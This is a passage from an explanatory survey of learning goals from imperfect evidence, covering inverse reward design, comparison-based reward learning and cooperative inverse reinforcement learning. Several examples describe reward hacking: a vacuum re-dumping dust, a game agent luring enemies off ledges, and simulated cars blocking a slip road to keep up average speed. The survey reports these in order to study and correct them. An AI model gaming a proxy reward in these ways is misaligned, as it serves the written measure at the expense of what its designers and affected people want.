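They also study a version that measures each probability relative to the original policy's. This version never does worse than the original policy, even over several decisions, whereas the unadjusted one can. For a single decision, the adjusted version is better if the original policy already favours the actions most likely to succeed, and the unadjusted one is better if it favours those least likely to succeed.

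The advantage over training on successes alone doesn't always extend to a series of decisions. Sarangi and Sinha construct a case in which training on successes alone beats both versions, whatever the margin and weight. Their favourable results therefore apply to a language model if its whole response counts as one action, but don't guarantee an advantage for a robot that has to walk to a cupboard, open it and reach for a tin.

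## Inverse reward design and learning from comparisons

People sometimes write down their goals, such as when an engineer programs a robot's reward function, but they often make mistakes. For example, a robot vacuum rewarded for collecting dust can get more reward by dumping the dust and collecting it again. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written function, or *proxy reward*, as evidence of what the designer wants rather than a definition of it. In inverse reward design (IRD), the behaviour to explain is how the designer wrote that function.

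In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She has only lawns and dirt paths in mind, so she doesn't think to penalise lava. When the robot later comes across lava, it drives straight in.

### From the proxy to the true reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, meaning the one she had in mind. Let w\* be the feature weights she really wants and w̃ the weights she writes. The probability that she writes w̃ is

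P(w̃ | w\*) = exp(β w\* · φ(w̃)) / Z(w\*)

where φ(w̃) is the feature expectation of a robot that pursues w̃ in the training environment, and β measures how good she is at writing reward functions. This is the Boltzmann-rational model with proxies in place of actions. Multiplying by a prior gives the posterior:

P(w\* | w̃) ∝ P(w\*) · exp(β w\* · φ(w̃)) / Z(w\*)

The normaliser Z(w\*) is the sum of exp(β w\* · φ(v)) over every proxy v that the designer could have written. To calculate each term, a program has to work out how the robot would behave under that proxy, and there may be infinitely many proxies. The program can't leave Z out, because its value is different for each candidate w\*.

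One approximation uses only a sample of proxies. Another turns the problem into ordinary IRL. The robot computes how it would behave under Alice's proxy in the training environment, treats that behavior as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and runs maximum-entropy IRL on those demonstrations. It uses a larger β when it assumes Alice is a more reliable designer.

### Why the robot avoids lava

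The training environment contains no lava, so every route there has a lava count of zero. The formula multiplies the weight on lava by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z, so Alice's proxy gives no information about that weight. If the robot's prior treats the weights as independent, its beliefs about the weight on lava don't change.

Suppose the robot knows that the target is worth 10 and that each square of dirt is worth −1. It thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. The direct route crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses six squares of dirt.

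| Value of lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −3 | 4 |
| 0 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 4 |
| Average | 7 | 4 |
| Worst case | −3 | 4 |

A robot that maximises its average reward still drives into the lava, so uncertainty alone doesn't protect it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of likely reward functions, so it takes the detour. But it would also avoid a pot of gold if Alice had forgotten to mention gold.

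Worst-case planning also depends on which value of a feature counts as zero. Suppose the program recorded the number of lava squares minus one. The direct route would then score 0 on this feature and the detour −1. The direct route would be worth 7 whatever the weight on lava, while the detour could be worth as little as −6, so the robot would take the direct route through the lava. In the researchers' tests, measuring features relative to their averages in the training environment worked best.

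The IRD experiments used grid maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass in training and included 5% lava in the test. Robots that used IRD and planned for the worst case entered lava substantially less often than robots that took the proxy literally. In another experiment, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but new squares looked like grass to one and like the target to the other. The robot couldn't tell which sensor Alice's reward should depend on, so it went to a target that both recognised.

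In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 numbers describing each square. IRD still helped it avoid lava if the proxy was a linear function of these numbers. IRD did worse if a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The researchers chose the proxies themselves or drew them at random, so the experiments don't show whether real designers make the kind of mistakes IRD assumes.

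### A flawed proxy as a failed attempt

Alice's proxy resembles a failed attempt because she tried to state her goal and got it wrong. The observer treats what she wrote as evidence of her goal but doesn't assume she wanted everything it leads to, just as someone watching the man in the kitchen wouldn't assume he meant to miss the tin.

IRD compares the proxy Alice wrote with others she could have written, so it doesn't need a success, unlike a method that compares successes with failures. People interpret language in a similar way. If someone tells them that some of the apples are red, they assume the rest aren't, because the speaker could have said "all". *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (2026) studies the reverse of Alice's case. There, the designer knows what the user wants, and the user has to infer from an object's design how it works.

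IRD also assumes that the designer is competent in the training environment, so that her proxy roughly succeeds there and fails only in places she wasn't thinking about. The observer therefore doesn't need a success label, but does need to know which environment she had in mind. IRD can correct for a lack of foresight, but an observer using it can badly misread a mistake the designer made in the training environment. If the training map had contained lava and Alice's proxy had mistakenly sent the robot through it, the observer would have taken this as evidence that she didn't mind lava.

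A designer can also fail because she misunderstands the robot. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) describes a supervisor who is confused about what some buttons do. Because of this, no reward function would both look right to her and lead the robot to the outcome she wants. An observer would have to infer her beliefs as well as her goal, as when someone reaches for something and fails to get it.

### Asking the designer for more

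In the later paper *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let a designer write a separate proxy reward for each environment and treat all the proxies as evidence about one true reward. This was faster and easier than writing a single reward that works in all the environments, and it gave better results.

Engineers revise a robot's reward whenever the robot misbehaves somewhere new. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) present a program that prompts these revisions earlier. It picks an environment that should reveal as much as possible about the true reward, and the designer then writes a reward that works there. In a simulated driving task, the program tended to pick edge cases where the current reward failed, and the car's behaviour in new environments improved faster than it did without this help.

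In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) instead ask the designer to choose between reward functions. In their example, Alice wants a program to buy cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her proxy until the program picks the best flight on the training list, a $7 nonstop. She never penalises overnight flights because the program never wrongly picked one, so the program later buys one.

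IRD alone can't fill this gap, because it learns from her proxy only that the $7 flight is best. The new method has her choose between two reward functions, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and another that would pick an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the $7 flight to both, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

A perfectly rational designer who picks the best of five proxies can give only five possible answers, whereas comparing them in pairs can reveal her complete ranking, which is one of 120 possible orders. In simulations, small sets of options gave better results in new environments than ordinary IRD after as few as five questions.

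### Comparing episodes

A person can also compare episodes directly. Researchers usually represent such choices with the *Bradley-Terry model*. If episodes A and B have total rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that the person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so if the reward is a weighted sum of features, any feature with the same value in both episodes cancels out. Suppose the person in the kitchen gives a weight of 1 to reaching the cupboard, 1 to opening the door and 2 to getting the tin.

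| Comparison | What differs | Difference in reward | Probability that he prefers the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success and late failure | Tin | 2 | 0.88 |
| Success and early failure | Door and tin | 3 | 0.95 |
| Late failure and early failure | Door | 1 | 0.73 |

He reached the cupboard on all three visits, so the weight on reaching it could be 100 or −100 without changing any of these probabilities. A formula that separates successes from failures leaves out the cupboard for the same reason. Comparisons also can't separate the weight on the tin from the weight on the gap it leaves on the shelf, and determine only their sum.

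### What a ranking adds to a label

Yes-or-no labels don't record which failure was worse, so they can't show whether someone who wants the tin also likes having the door open. If he ranks the late failure above the early one, that is evidence that he likes the door open.

A ranking also provides more comparisons than success and failure labels do. A complete ranking of 12 episodes gives 66 pairs in which one episode is better. The labels give 36 such pairs if six episodes are successes, and none if all 12 are failures.

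*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) uses rankings to learn from poor demonstrations. Its program, T-REX, trains a network to assign a reward to each state so that higher-ranked episodes have higher totals. A ranking rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would give every episode the same total. T-REX mostly compares short stretches of episodes, which gives it thousands of training examples from a few demonstrations. It then learns a policy that maximises the inferred reward.

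For each of eight Atari games, the researchers took 12 demonstration episodes from a program that was still learning to play and ranked them by score. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games. In Breakout it averaged 221 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. In Hero it scored zero, although the best demonstration scored 13,235.

A high score doesn't prove that T-REX inferred the goal. In Q\*bert it averaged 32,346 points, compared with 800 for the best demonstration, but its inferred reward matched the real score poorly. The agent had learned to score repeatedly by getting an enemy to jump off the edge. In Pong, the inferred reward favored long games that neither side clearly won.

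The rankings also contained a lot of information about the goal. The researchers based most of them on the real score. Before asking online workers to compare episodes, they told them what each game was about. The workers ranked between 63% and 88% of pairs correctly, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

In another test, Brown and colleagues ranked episodes without a judge. They took episodes of simulated robots learning to move and ranked those from later in training above earlier ones. The results were mostly comparable to those from the true rankings. This is promising for an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal, because the observer only has to assume that the agent is getting better at whatever it is trying to do.

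### Comparisons in current systems

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained Robometer, the reward model that Thiruvenkadam and colleagues later adapted with examples of failure. They used comparisons because progress is hard to measure in a failed episode. The model learned from over a million episodes, most with an instruction. In a successful episode, its progress target rises steadily from start to finish. A failed episode may have no progress target, but the model can still learn that a success with the same instruction is better.

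The researchers trained versions of the model with and without comparisons and failures, then tested them on robot videos from new scenes. The ranking score below is 1 if the model puts every pair of episodes in the right order and −1 if it reverses them all.

| Training | Ranking score | Average reward gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failed episodes | 0.54 | 0.24 |
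| Progress and comparisons, with failed episodes | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Comparisons helped even without real failures, because the program can make its own bad examples by playing part of a successful video backwards or pairing a video with the wrong instruction. Training a real robot on one task with Robometer raised its success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for another reward model. But Robometer also receives the instruction, so it doesn't infer a goal.

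Comparisons can also correct a flawed proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) drops the assumption that the proxy works well in training. In one of its tests, the proxy rewards self-driving cars for a high average speed on a motorway, so the cars block a slip road to keep other vehicles from joining and slowing the traffic.

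Their program compares episodes from the policy that the proxy produces with episodes from a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers, and learns a correction to add to the proxy. If the proxy ranks two episodes wrongly, either raising the reward of the better one or lowering the reward of the worse one could fix the ranking, and the comparison doesn't show which is right. The program is biased towards lowering the worse one, on the assumption that designers' mistakes usually make bad behaviour look too good. This bias weakens as the program collects more comparisons.

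By the end of training, the method matched or beat every method it was compared with in simulated traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a gardening game. This included insulin dosing, where the proxy undervalued good behaviour because good care cost money. A program with access to the true reward generated all the preferences, so the results don't show how well the method would work with people's judgements.

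*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) returns to a cautious approach. It trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies, all sufficiently correlated with the true reward, without trying to work out which one is right.

### One formula for three kinds of evidence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that demonstrations, proxy rewards and comparisons all fit one formula. A person chooses an option c from a set C, and the probability of that choice is

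P(c | r, C) = exp(β · E[r(ξ) | c]) / Σ exp(β · E[r(ξ) | c′])

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. E[r(ξ) | c] is the average reward of the episodes ξ that option c stands for. Jeon and colleagues call the link between an option and its episodes the *grounding*.

| Evidence | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every episode the person could have produced | That episode |
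| Proxy reward | Every proxy the designer could have written | What the robot would do under that proxy in the training environment |
| Comparison | The two episodes shown | The chosen episode |

When β is 1, the last row is the Bradley-Terry model. The formula also covers less obvious evidence, such as a person switching a robot off. The person could have left it running, so the robot can infer that stopping was better than what it was about to do.

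If the choices are independent given the true reward, an observer can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities. Alice's proxy left lava equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. Suppose she now compares the two routes and prefers the detour. With β equal to 1, the probability of this choice is 0.999 if lava is worth −10, 0.047 if it is worth 0, and almost zero if it is worth 10. The robot's probability that lava is worth −10 rises from one third to about 0.95. Its average reward for the direct route falls from 7 to about −2.5, so even a robot that isn't cautious now takes the detour.

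In their simulations, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative kind of feedback when the robot knew little about the reward. Comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning.

The formula's accuracy depends on how well the observer understands the options and what each one represents. In the failed reach, the demonstration must represent the outcomes the person expected rather than the miss.

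### When the person knows about the observer

Ordinary IRL assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model a game between a person and a robot. Both get the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person may therefore accept a worse result now to teach the robot.

In one of their examples, a person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. She can make two items, and then the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that saw this would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

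The researchers also compared teaching with expert demonstrations in a simulated grid, using 500 random reward functions. An expert might go straight to the best spot and stay there, while a teacher would also visit other good spots. A robot using maximum-entropy IRL did significantly better after watching the teacher. Such games are hard to solve, and early work usually considered about ten or fewer possible reward parameters. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends the approach to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward parameters.

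Someone who is teaching may also fail on purpose. If the person in the kitchen knows that a robot is watching, he might reach for the tin, knowing he will miss, to show that the shelf is too high. A robot that ignores this possibility could wrongly conclude that he expected to reach it.
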